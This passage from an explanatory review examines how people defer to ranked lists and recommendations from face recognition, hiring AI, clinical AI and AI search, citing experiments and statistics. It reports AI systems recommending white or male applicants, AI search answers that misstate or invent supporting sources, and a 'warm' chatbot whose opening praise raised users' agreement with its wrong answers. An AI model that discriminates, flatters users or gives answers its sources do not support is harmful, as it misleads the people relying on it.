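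White and colleagues put the eight faces in random order, so their results don't show whether rank influenced anyone, but they do show that users may be able to correct few of the software's errors. In a benchmark test on 1.6 million police photographs, the same software put the right person among its top eight about 90% of the time. White and colleagues estimate that human errors would roughly halve that figure. Longer lists may not help, because they also contain more lookalikes. In a 2018 study by Heyer and colleagues, both novices and professional reviewers made more errors as the number of candidates grew.

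### Sensitivity and threshold

Someone who accepts too many false matches may be bad at telling faces apart or too willing to call two faces a match. Signal detection theory separates these two problems. In this theory, each pair of photographs gives the viewer some impression of similarity, and the viewer calls the pair a match when that impression is stronger than some threshold. Pairs that show the same person give a stronger impression on average, but some pairs that show different people give a stronger impression than some that show the same person, because some strangers look alike and some people look very different in photographs taken on different days.

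Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. It describes how well the viewer can tell matches from non-matches. The threshold, or criterion (c), describes how much similarity the viewer demands. It is zero when the viewer is neutral and positive when they are reluctant to call a match. Lowering it makes the viewer accept more true matches and also more strangers, with no change in ability. With H for the share of true matches accepted and F for the share of strangers accepted,

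d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) used these measures to study how a computer's verdict affects people. The researchers gave 376 volunteers in Maryland a paper test with 12 difficult pairs of faces, and analysed the answers of 343 after excluding people who got two easy celebrity pairs wrong. Volunteers rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from certain that the faces belonged to different people to certain that they belonged to the same person. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which supposedly came from a computer or from another human. The researchers swapped the labels between two versions of the test, so each label was right half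 of the time and ignoring it would not have made a volunteer less accurate.

| Label | True matches accepted | Strangers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

For the "same person" label, z(0.72) is 0.58 and z(0.25) is −0.67. Sensitivity is the difference between them, about 1.25, and the threshold is half their sum with the sign reversed, about 0.05. The "different people" label gives almost the same sensitivity but a much higher threshold. Volunteers could tell the faces apart about equally well under both labels, but they needed less similarity to judge two faces a match under the "same person" label.

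Fysh and Bindemann had earlier proposed that labels affect decisions by drawing people's attention away from the faces. That should have reduced sensitivity, but Howard and colleagues found no significant reduction. A small one is still possible, since sensitivity (d′) was somewhat lower with the "same person" label and the margins of error are wide. The shift in threshold was modest. Volunteers accepted about eight more strangers in every hundred with the "same person" label than with the "different people" label, and their ratings were 0.39 points higher on average on the seven-point scale.

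The labels had the same effect whether they supposedly came from a computer or a person, even though 18% of volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify someone and only 8% distrusted computers. So the bias may not be specific to machines, and a colleague's opinion might have the same effect.

An examiner should demand more similarity from a candidate who came out of a search of 40 million people, but a message that the computer has found a match seems to make people demand less. The effect also seems to grow when the task is harder. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that the computer's decision influenced people more when the faces were masked, and *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports greater reliance when people have to hurry.

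### When the software is the better judge

Howard's labels were right only half the time, so following them could not help. Real face recognition software is now much more accurate than most people. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports five experiments with members of the British public in which following the computer would usually have been the best strategy. Participants first judged 84 pairs of faces without help, then another 84 with the computer's answer shown on the screen. A real face recognition system had classified all 168 pairs correctly, so the researchers added a few errors, mostly on the pairs that were hardest for the system.

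In the first experiment, the computer was right on 97.6% of pairs, and the researchers told participants so. Participants got 75% right alone and 83% with the computer's help. Always following it would have given them 82 correct answers out of 84, but they averaged about 70, so they must have overruled at least 12 correct answers each, on average. This under-reliance caused far more errors than the computer's two wrong answers could have.

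They did not catch those errors reliably either. When the computer wrongly labelled two different people as the same person, participants' accuracy on those pairs was about 15 percentage points lower than when people judged them without its help. Accuracy was about 5 points lower when it wrongly labelled two photographs of one person as different people. These figures come from only four pairs of faces, but a later experiment used more. In that experiment, the computer was right on 90.5% of pairs, and one group saw it make its errors on pairs that at least 89% of people judge correctly without help. Carragher and Hancock expected this group to outperform the computer by correcting its obvious mistakes and following it on everything else. Instead, the group scored 82.9%, and a wrong answer from the computer still lowered their accuracy on the easy pairs.

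People did not follow the computer blindly. When it was right on only 55% of pairs, their accuracy hardly changed (73.9% alone and 73.6% with it). The result was much the same when the researchers told participants only that the computer would be right on most pairs. Participants seem to have had some sense of how good the computer was overall, but little idea of when it was wrong, which they needed to know to correct its errors.

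Comparing two photographs is simpler than searching a candidate list, where the user also has to choose among several lookalikes. People may rely on software more in one task than in the other.

### Do scores change the decision?

Many systems display a score beside each candidate as well as a rank. Dror and Wertheim tested the effect of these scores in two further experiments, each with new prints and about 55,000 comparisons. On some lists they widened the range of scores by raising the highest and lowering the lowest. This had no significant overall effect on missed matches in either experiment (p = 0.19 and p = 0.47).

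According to the report's abstract, rank affected the examiners but the scores of the matching prints did not. However, in one experiment, examiners missed fewer matches when the matching print had a higher score, and Dror and Wertheim suggest that they were deferring to the score. In the other, examiners spent longer on candidates with higher scores. Rank had no significant overall effect on missed matches in the main experiment, so the evidence for a contrast between rank and scores comes mostly from false identifications and comparison times.

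The closest test with faces is Stewart and Kukucka's *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025). The researchers showed 149 American adults a surveillance image of a robber and three faces that a search had supposedly returned. They randomly assigned the faces confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. None of the faces was the robber's, so anyone who picked one accused an innocent person.

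| Confidence score | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

Participants thought a face looked more like the robber when it had a higher score, but the scores did not change whom they identified (p = 0.94). According to the paper's discussion, automation bias impeded attempts to identify the culprit, which is a stronger claim than these results support. Only 110 people picked a face, so the study could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points, though it could certainly have detected a strong tendency to choose the face with the top score.

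The first face always had a score of 98, the second 90 and the third 84, so participants saw a ranked list. The higher similarity ratings may therefore come from the scores, the order or both. Neither the scores nor the order had a visible effect on which face people chose.

The scores might still have made people more willing to choose someone. Even the lowest score, 84, sounds like a good match, and 74% of participants identified one of the three innocent men. In signal detection terms, high scores may lower the threshold for every candidate at once, which comparing candidates would not reveal. To test this, researchers would need a group that saw the same faces without scores.

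Information about the candidates' pasts had a clearer effect. In a second task, Stewart and Kukucka randomly described one man as having committed similar crimes, one as already in prison at the time of the robbery and one as a former member of the Coast Guard. Of the 84 people who identified someone, 51% chose the man with the similar crimes, compared with 26% and 23% for the other two. The first task used white faces and the second used black faces, so the type of information may not fully explain the difference between the tasks.

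The fingerprint and face studies therefore agree fairly well about the effect of scores. In both, scores affected how people looked at candidates (how long they spent or how similar the faces seemed) more clearly than what they finally decided. Carragher and Hancock likewise found that adding a similarity score to the computer's answer made no significant difference to accuracy. Howard's labels did change decisions, perhaps because "same person" is already a conclusion, whereas a user who sees a score of 98 still has to reach one. That would fit the earlier finding that automation bias is stronger when a system recommends an action than when it only supplies information.

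### From volunteers to trained examiners

The fingerprint results apply most directly to practice, because they come from qualified examiners who believed they were doing real work. Most of the face studies used members of the public, and their results apply to some professionals better than others.

Passport staff seem to be no better at matching faces than the public. The review staff did as badly as students, and *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) found that officers who compared photographs with people standing in front of them accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" photographs. The seven specialist facial examiners in the candidate-list study picked the wrong face much less often than the other groups, but they missed the applicant just as often. Results from the public may therefore exaggerate how often a specialist would identify an innocent lookalike,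 but probably not how often a specialist would overlook the right person. With only seven examiners, the size of their advantage is uncertain.

Many people who run face searches are not specialists. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in comparing faces. Across seven government agencies, untrained users had run nearly 60,000 searches. Ordinary volunteers are a reasonable stand-in for these users, although agents do more searches and have more at stake, since false matches have contributed to wrongful arrests.

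Being good at matching faces does not necessarily protect someone from bias, and none of these face experiments tested whether specialists resist labels or scores. Stewart and Kukucka cite two studies in which information about the case swayed experts. In a 2019 study by van den Eeden and colleagues, misleading information influenced experienced crime-scene investigators as much as students. In a 2006 study by Dror and Charlton, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. Experts may not be equally vulnerable to computer scores, since in Stewart and Kukucka's own experiment case information changed whom people identified but scores did not.

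Working conditions also matter. Half of the lists in the passport test contained the applicant, but White and colleagues cite an estimate that only about one in 400 real applications is fraudulent. At 60 lists a day, an officer would see a fraud about once every seven working days. People are more likely to miss things that rarely occur, so officers probably miss more frauds at work than they did in the test. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that software can help people notice rare mismatches, though it can also bias them. Border officers have only seconds to decide, which should make them rely more on the software. Forensic examiners may have weeks or months, and the fingerprint results suggest that a candidate's position in the list matters least when people take their time.

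## Do reviewers correct a poor shortlist?

Two recruiters can reasonably disagree about which applicant would do a job best, whereas a fingerprint comparison has a right answer. This leaves more room for the software's recommendation to decide the outcome and for the recruiter's own prejudices to affect it. Employers and lawmakers nevertheless count on a person to catch bad recommendations. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review, and the EU's AI Act relies on human oversight to limit discrimination.

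### Ten ranked applicants

In *The application of AI in digital HRM*, Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024) gave 93 people a dashboard showing ten job applicants, supposedly ranked by an AI. Nine in ten participants were full-time students. They filled two posts, head of a marketing department and manager of a psychosocial facility, and had up to ten minutes for each to pick and rank the five best applicants. The researchers had written the rankings themselves, placing two applicants too high and one too low in each.

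The opening page showed the ranking, with a score and a few keywords for each person. Participants had to click on an applicant's name to see their education, abilities and personality in detail. Those details were enough to expose the errors. Participants could click once more to read the applicant's conversation with a chatbot.

In the first task, 36 participants looked at the top-ranked applicant's details more than at anyone else's, and in the second task 20 did. If rank had made no difference, each applicant should have been the most viewed for about a tenth of the participants. The three lowest-ranked applicants got little attention.

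In 31 of the 186 selections, the participant opened no details, and all 31 contained an error. In the other 155, people who spread their clicks evenly across the applicants chose better than people who concentrated on a few, partly because they also looked at more details overall. Reading the chatbot conversations made no measurable difference.

Malin and colleagues describe the uneven attention as status quo bias, a preference for whatever option is already in place, and recommend showing applicants unranked or in random order. That may be good advice, but the experiment didn't test it, because every participant saw a ranking. People may start with the first name on any list, ranked or not. Most applicants were also ranked correctly, so the top one was worth a close look. Careful people may both click more evenly and choose better, which would explain the link between the two. The study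 shows that some people accept a ranking without checking it and make mistakes as a result, but it doesn't show how many of those mistakes they would have made with an unranked list.

### Recommendations that favour one race

Wilson and colleagues tested whether people correct an AI that prefers applicants of one race. They recruited American adults online and analysed the choices of 528. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the applicants were white and two were black, Asian or Hispanic. An earlier group of participants had rated the work histories of these four about equally good. The fifth applicant was plainly unqualified. Anyone who avoided him had to pick two people from one group and one from the other, so their choice showed which group they favoured. All the applicants were men, and their names and club memberships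 indicated their race.

The jobs were either high-status, such as construction manager, or low-status, such as housekeeper. Participants first chose without AI. In three more rounds, they saw yes-or-no recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or completely one-sided. The table gives the percentage of recommendations that favoured white applicants and the estimated percentage of participants who favoured them.

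| Recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: participants | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All for white applicants | 100 | 90.4 | 100 | 84.8 |
| Mostly for white applicants | 73.7 | 75.0 | 76.5 | 70.4 |
| Balanced | 50 | 48.8 | 50 | 53.7 |
| None shown | – | 49.3 | – | 41.4 |
| Mostly for the other group | 26.3 | 25.0 | 23.5 | 22.7 |
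| All for the other group | 0 | 9.3 | 0 | 13.8 |

When the AI was moderately biased, the participants' preferences were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. They resisted only when its recommendations were completely one-sided, and then about one time in ten.

Hiring experience, familiarity with AI and stated beliefs about race did not help predict who would follow the recommendations. Scores on an implicit association test, a timed sorting task that measures how strongly someone links a racial group with high or low status, did not help either. People who thought the recommendations were good or important tended to follow them more, but even those who called them poor often chose differently after seeing them.

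The abstract reports that taking the association test before screening can raise the selection of applicants who don't fit the stereotype by 13%. The evidence for this is weak. Task order had a significant effect in combination with job status, but none of the follow-up comparisons between individual groups was significant.

The four qualified applicants were about equally good, so participants could follow the AI without choosing a worse applicant. Someone who can't choose between two similar résumés might sensibly use a recommendation to break the tie. The 90% figure therefore shows that reviewers' choices can reproduce an AI's racial preference when applicants are close, as they often are near the top of a strong field, but not that people would reject a clearly better applicant nine times out of ten. Wilson and colleagues also excluded the 15% of rounds in which participants chose the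 unqualified man, whom the AI never recommended. This was a reasonable check on attention, but it removed some choices that went against the AI.

### Recruiters and bankers in Italy and Germany

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study led by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found much weaker effects among professionals. The researchers first had 528 members of the public, who became the "applicants" for jobs and loans, do two tasks. In one, they added up numbers for five minutes. In the other, they received money to invest and decided how much of the proceeds to return to the lender.

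The researchers then trained AI models to predict the applicants' results. A "generic" model used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

Finally, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third worked alone, a third saw the fair AI's grades and a third saw the generic AI's. Their pay depended partly on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers told them which characteristics the AI took into account, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

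Participants chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, even when the grades were two points apart. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, so by that standard they relied on it too little. In a summary, the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that they "largely ignored AI advice".

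The advice still affected who got the jobs and loans. Participants without AI favoured women over otherwise similar men. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair one did not remove the participants' bias about nationality. A shift of a few percentage points has little effect on any one decision, but the generic AI shifted decisions in the same direction whenever a man and a woman competed.

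Several things could explain why these professionals followed the AI so much less than Wilson's volunteers. They had experience with similar decisions, and the researchers had asked them for their own preferences beforehand. They also compared six short facts about each person, while Wilson's volunteers read five résumés under time pressure. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which of these mattered.

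Gaudeul and colleagues also interviewed 13 of the participants and held workshops with them. These participants thought they were better than an AI at judging an applicant's softer qualities, but wanted more guidance on when to override it. When their view of fairness conflicted with their company's interests, they put the company first. A reviewer with these priorities may recognise a discriminatory ranking and still follow it, which would look like automation bias in a record of their decisions.

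### Automation bias or selective adherence?

A rival explanation from research on public administration is selective adherence, meaning that people follow an algorithm's advice mainly when it matches what they already believe, such as an ethnic stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, reported three experiments with between 605 and 1,345 participants, who overrode the algorithm's advice when other evidence contradicted it but were more inclined to follow advice that fitted ethnic stereotypes. This selective pattern does not seem to have appeared in the experiment with civil servants, so it has not been established among officials.

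The two explanations call for different remedies. If people follow any advice, a fairer algorithm should produce fairer decisions. If they follow only the advice that suits them, they may ignore a fair algorithm and use a biased one as an excuse.

Ordinary prejudice is easy to mistake for either of them. Suppose a recruiter chooses between a white and a black applicant for a high-status job, and without advice she picks the white applicant 60% of the time. The table uses invented figures to show how often she would agree with an AI under each explanation.

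| Explanation | Agrees when the AI recommends the white applicant | Agrees when the AI recommends the black applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Prejudice, with no effect of advice | 60% | 40% |
| Automation bias | 80% | 60% |
| Selective adherence | 80% | 40% |

In all three cases, she agrees with the AI more often when its advice matches the stereotype. The cases differ in how far the advice moves her from the choice she would have made alone. Under automation bias, it moves her by 20 percentage points in either direction. Under selective adherence, it moves her by 20 points towards the white applicant and not at all towards the black one. To tell the cases apart, a study needs to measure choices without advice, and then give advice that sometimes fits the stereotype and sometimes contradicts it.

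In Wilson's experiment, one-sided recommendations for white applicants to high-status jobs increased the share of participants who favoured those applicants by 41 percentage points compared with no AI. One-sided recommendations for the other group increased the share who favoured that group by 40 percentage points. The advice had almost the same effect whether or not it fitted the stereotype, as automation bias predicts.

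For low-status jobs, advice against the stereotype had a larger effect than advice that fit it when compared with no AI (43 points versus 28), but a smaller effect when compared with balanced recommendations (31 versus 40). Neither comparison clearly supports selective adherence. The one-sided recommendations are the better test here because the moderate bias that the paper labels as fitting the stereotype favoured white applicants even for low-status jobs.

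Participants who said the recommendations were unimportant showed the reverse of selective adherence. One-sided advice changed their choices by only 4% on average when it fitted the stereotype, but by 49% when it contradicted it. This result came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs replication. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognise a familiar kind of discrimination more easily and discount it. They also cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach on German and Turkish applicants, in which people relied less on the AI once they noticed its bias.

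Gaudeul's experiment can also separate the explanations, because the researchers recorded each person's preferences before showing any advice. Those preferences had the same influence on people's choices with either AI as with none, so the data fit a small general effect of advice on top of existing preferences. The researchers conclude that people followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own, but this does not by itself show selective adherence. A recruiter who already prefers men will agree more often with an AI that prefers men, even if the AI has no special influence on him. The same problem affects a 2023 study by Selten and colleagues, cited in the paper, which reported that front-line officials trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgement.

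The results of Alon-Barkat and Busuioc may still be compatible with Wilson's. Their participants overrode the algorithm when other evidence contradicted it. Wilson's participants had four similar résumés, so they had little reason to reject a recommendation unless they suspected it was racially biased. Jovchevski and colleagues' definition of automation bias requires that contrary evidence be available, so much of what Wilson observed may not count. People may follow an AI when the evidence is balanced and overrule it when the evidence is clearly against it. If so, a recruiter would correct a ranking that put an unqualified person first, but not one that consistently put men slightly ahead of equally good women.

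### Research abstracts, emissions figures and diagnoses

Researchers reviewing the evidence on a question often screen thousands of titles and abstracts to decide which papers to read in full. *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a preprint, reports experiments on this task with 977 students, graduates and professionals. Some participants saw an AI recommend each abstract, some saw it disapprove and some had no AI. The abstracts also appeared with the name of a prestigious journal, an obscure one or none.

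The AI's verdicts biased decisions in all three samples. Journal prestige had little effect, except that people included more irrelevant papers when those papers supposedly came from a prestigious journal. This doesn't show that people defer to AI more than to other authorities, because a journal's name doesn't indicate whether a paper is relevant to the review, whereas the AI's verdict was a direct judgment of the abstract. In Howard's face experiment, the same kind of verdict supposedly came from either a computer or a human, and the two had equal influence.

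In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants saw each figure beside the table it came from and either accepted it or flagged it as wrong. The analysis covered seven figures per person, four of them wrong, and participants judged about two-thirds of the figures correctly.

Participants in Beck and colleagues' study caught 82% of errors such as a mistyped digit and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they had to apply a reporting rule to spot. Many of them probably didn't understand the rule well enough to find the right figure on their own. Every participant saw the AI's suggestions, so Beck and colleagues can't tell how many of the missed errors came from deference and how many from a lack of knowledge.

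Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they flagged one as wrong. They flagged fewer figures than the other half and let more errors through, which the abstract presents as a sign that people take shortcuts. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), although the difference in accuracy disappeared in a fuller statistical model. Overruling a ranked list probably takes more effort than typing a number, because a recruiter who rejects the top applicant has to find someone better, perhaps by reading dozens more applications.

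About 1,200 of the participants had answered questions about AI a week earlier, and the more sceptical ones were more accurate. They caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a stricter threshold for accepting figures than better judgement. Suspicion was a good policy in this experiment because four of the seven figures were wrong. Flagging all seven would have scored 57%, and accepting all seven would have scored 43%. With a system that is right 95% of the time, the same suspicion could easily make people less accurate.

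In medicine, AI may influence decisions too little as well as too much. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed four studies in which 330 clinicians made more than 15,000 decisions about MRI scans, heart traces, X-rays and other cases. The clinicians' final decisions agreed with the AI's up to 81% of the time. Agreement alone doesn't show reliance, so the paper also measured how often the AI changed a clinician's mind and whether the change was for the better.

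In the MRI study, they found strong self-anchoring, which means that clinicians stuck to their own wrong answers when the AI could have corrected them. The score was 6.94. The paper's formulas suggest that this is a ratio of odds, with harmful cases of sticking to one's own answer on top and helpful switches to the AI's answer underneath. For example, if clinicians made 1,000 decisions, wrongly kept their own answer in 177 and rightly switched in 30, the ratio would be

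(177/823) ÷ (30/970) ≈ 7.

These clinicians apparently lost more from ignoring good advice than they gained from accepting it. In the tumour-cell experiment described earlier, medical experts likewise seldom gave up a correct judgement because of wrong advice. But studies of this kind usually ask for the clinician's own answer before revealing the AI's, and committing to an answer may make people more reluctant to change it. A doctor who sees the AI's answer first may be easier to influence. The four studies also compare the clinician's answer with only one AI prediction per case. A ranked list of possible diagnoses, with the right one near the bottom or missing, would be more like a shortlist.

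### Applicants below the cut-off

Only one of these studies used a true ranking, and none hid the lower-ranked options from participants, so they provide only indirect evidence about the effects of a cut-off.

| Study | What participants saw | True ranking? | Relevance to items below a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malin and colleagues | Ten applicants in order | Yes | Low-ranked people get less attention even when they are visible |
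| Wilson and colleagues | Five résumés with yes-or-no recommendations | No | Reviewers seldom rescue people the AI passes over |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Pairs of applicants with AI grades | No | Small biases in grades can affect who gets through |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | Advice from an algorithm | No | None directly |
| *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* | One abstract with an AI verdict | No | An AI's disapproval can sway people who have the abstract in front of them |
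| Beck and colleagues | One figure to accept or flag | No | None directly |
| Campagner and colleagues | One AI prediction per case | No | None directly |

Real recruiters often have less chance to correct the software than these participants did. Malin and colleagues cite an average of 250 applications for a post at an international company, compared with ten in their experiment. The software may screen out many applicants before a person reads their applications, which is one of the complaints in the lawsuit against the software company Workday.

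Wilson's moderate bias came from a simulation with this kind of cut-off. Three language models ranked résumés by how closely they matched a job description, and the researchers counted who made the top tenth. When white and black men competed for high-status jobs, white men took 83.5% of those places on average. In the experiment itself, however, participants saw equal numbers from each group.

Suppose instead that 100 white and 100 black men, all equally qualified, apply for a high-status job, and the software sends a recruiter only its top 20. At the simulated rate, about 17 of them are white and 3 are black. If the recruiter ignores race and the software's ranking and invites ten of the 20, she will invite 8.5 white men and 1.5 black men on average. If she notices the imbalance and invites all three black applicants, she still has to fill the other seven places with white men. To invite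 equal numbers, she would have to go back to the applications the software held back, which include 97 from equally qualified black men.

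## What changes when AI search gives an answer instead of a list?

Someone reading a ranked list can see other options further down, but AI search doesn't show most of them. The system still ranks pages, but a language model then writes a reply from a few of them, so the user gets a paragraph or a single recommendation, such as one hotel, with some links.

This form of search has spread quickly. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same 12,000 queries on Google in 2024 and 2025. In the United States, the share that produced an AI answer rose from 42% to 67%. The queries came from research collections, so these figures don't measure how often people see AI answers in everyday searches. A study of real searches in March 2025 found AI summaries on 18% of them.

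### Where the rankings are

Suppose a traveller asks which hotel near the station to book. The table uses invented numbers to show how a typical system might answer, though products differ in the details.

| Step | What the system does | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Turns the question into search queries and fetches 200 pages | Every other page |
| Rank | Scores the 200 pages and keeps the top 20 | 180 pages |
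| Select passages | Splits the 20 pages into passages and keeps the best ten | Most of the text on those pages |
| Write | A language model reads the ten passages and recommends a hotel | The other hotels |
| Attach sources | Links the answer to three pages | Other pages that shaped the answer |

Each step involves deciding what comes first and where to cut off the rest. With an ordinary results page, the system retrieves and ranks the results, and the traveller decides what to read and which hotel to pick. When AI search gives an answer instead, the system makes those decisions too, and she sees only the outcome.

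Errors can build up even when no single step is especially bad. If the best hotel has an 80% chance of surviving each of the first four steps, it reaches the answer in about 41% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The true figure would probably be higher, because a page that scores well at one step tends to score well at the next. But the traveller can't tell whether the best hotel dropped out, or at which step.

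The change can also help her. A model that reads passages from 20 pages covers more than the students in the eye-tracking studies, who seldom looked below the sixth result, so it might find the right page at rank 15 that she would have missed. She can also ask for alternatives, or scroll down to the ordinary results if the page has them. But AI search often recommends a single option, which seems to strengthen automation bias.

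In Aral and colleagues' data, AI answers varied less than ordinary results and linked less often to websites with little traffic. They also linked to fewer sources listed as highly credible in a media-rating database. The narrower range therefore doesn't seem to come from stricter selection for quality.

### Do people still open the pages?

The best-known figures come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which analysed the browsing records of 900 American adults. On pages with an AI summary, people clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, against 15% on pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits. Counting both kinds of link, people clicked about 40% less often when there was a summary (about 9% of visits against 15%). They also ended their browsing session more often after seeing a summary (26% against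 16%).

The summaries may not have caused all of this difference. Google produced one for 53% of searches with ten or more words, but for only 8% of searches with one or two. Someone who types a shop's name probably wants to visit its website, while someone who types a full question may want only a fact and might click less even without a summary.

Pew's measurements are also imprecise. Pew repeated each search in April to check for a summary, so some people may not have seen the summary it recorded. It collected at most three links from each summary, so it could have counted a click on a fourth as leaving Google for another site. The 1% figure may therefore be slightly too low, but it would have to be far too low for most people to be using the source links.

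Fewer clicks don't necessarily mean over-reliance. A correct summary saves the user time, and about two-thirds of all searches in Pew's data ended without a click on any result. The harm depends on what people do when the summary is wrong.

### Faster, and as accurate until the model errs

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues randomly assigned people to use either ordinary search or search with a large language model (LLM). An earlier version, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), describes the task. Ninety Americans imagined they ran a delivery business and chose between two SUVs five times. The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space for its length. One group used a search engine that returned links, and the other used a tool built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, that answered in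 prose.

People with the LLM tool finished faster, wrote fewer but more complex queries and enjoyed the experience more. Their decisions were about as accurate as the other group's when the tool's information was reliable, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong.

The researchers made an error likely by giving everyone the same last pair of cars, which included a 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The task asked for cargo space with the rear seats folded down, but the model tended to report the 4Runner's space with them up. This made the roomiest car look like the smallest. The mistake is hard to notice because the number is a real measurement of the right car.

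One recurring error about one car is a narrow basis for judging how people handle errors in general. GPT-3.5 was also much weaker than current models, so the experiment is better evidence of how people respond to a plausible wrong answer than of how often they will encounter one. In a second experiment, people noticed more of the errors when coloured highlighting marked doubtful information.

Other comparisons also suggest the outcome depends on the quality of the answers. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites a study by Kaiser and colleagues in which ChatGPT users visited fewer websites than Google users but chose equally well. It also cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which people who answered medical questions with AI checked other sources less and did worse than people without it.

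### References and trust

Links to sources let users compare the answer with the evidence. But Aral and colleagues report that, in a large experiment, references made people trust AI search results more even when the links were incorrect or invented. The effect was larger among people with less education and people who worked outside technology.

Trusting an answer more because it has sources is reasonable if answers with sources are usually better. The experiment suggests that people do this without checking whether the sources justify the extra trust. But the experiment measured reported trust, and people who trust an answer more may still check it before making an important decision.

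Bad references are common enough to matter. Aral and colleagues cite a 2025 audit in which clinicians helped validate the results. Even for one of the best systems, the cited sources did not support about 30% of individual claims, and nearly half of the responses were not fully supported. These are not error rates, because an unsupported claim can still be true, but the user can't confirm it by opening the link.

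Sometimes an AI answer reverses the finding of a real source. In one case the paper describes, Google's AI search reported that women who had an abortion were four times more likely to develop an infection, but the study it referred to had found the higher risk among women who had opted out of abortion. A reader would have had to open the study to discover the error, and Pew's figures suggest that very few people open the sources.

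### When do people check?

Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. Each question appeared beside an answer, with links, from a chatbot built on GPT-4.1. Three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button to search Google or use any other source. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

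Most participants checked either every answer or none. Of the 199, 82 opened a source other than an AI tool for all six questions, 63 did so for none, and 54 were in between. Whether the chatbot was right had no measurable effect on whether they checked. Always checking catches more errors but takes up the time that AI search was supposed to save, while people who never check catch an error only if they already know enough to recognize it. Checking the doubtful answers would help most, but participants showed little ability to pick those out.

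Even those who checked rarely used the chatbot's links, which led to only 1% of the non-AI pages they opened. They ran their own searches instead. This is arguably the better check, because a page the chatbot links to is likely to support its answer.

People who trusted chatbots less were more likely to look elsewhere. Yazan and colleagues treat trust as an attitude people brought with them, but measured it after the six questions, so some participants may have lost trust because they checked and found mistakes. People also opened more non-AI sources when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but this finding has the same problem because they gave that rating after answering.

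Consulting another AI tool was associated with higher accuracy, but using ordinary web search was not. This isn't a good reason to avoid web search, because the researchers wrote most of the questions to be confusing for search tools and chose the wrong answers from the misleading ones that appeared most often in search results. Someone who checked a wrong answer on Google could easily find a page that repeated it.

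Half of the chatbots were also "warm": they opened with praise for the question, used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. The odds that a participant agreed with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot (e^0.72 ≈ 2.05, p = 0.03). The paper emphasises this as a cause of over-reliance, but the odds of agreeing with a right answer rose by nearly as much (e^0.66 ≈ 1.93, p = 0.057), so a warm tone may make people more likely to agree with an answer, right or wrong. The warm tone did not significantly reduce participants' accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong.

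### Summary first or evidence first

Google usually places its AI summary above the search results, and Amazon places one above its customer reviews. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether this order matters. They showed 278 Americans four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants read the product description, then either an AI summary of the reviews or four of the reviews, and then the other. After each stage, they rated their attitude to the product on a five-point scale. The summary and the reviews were each either positive or negative, so they contradicted each other half the time.

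The paper estimates how far the summary moved people's attitudes in its own direction. For someone with an average rating beforehand, the estimate is

shift = 0.387 − 0.232v + 0.503f − 0.362vf

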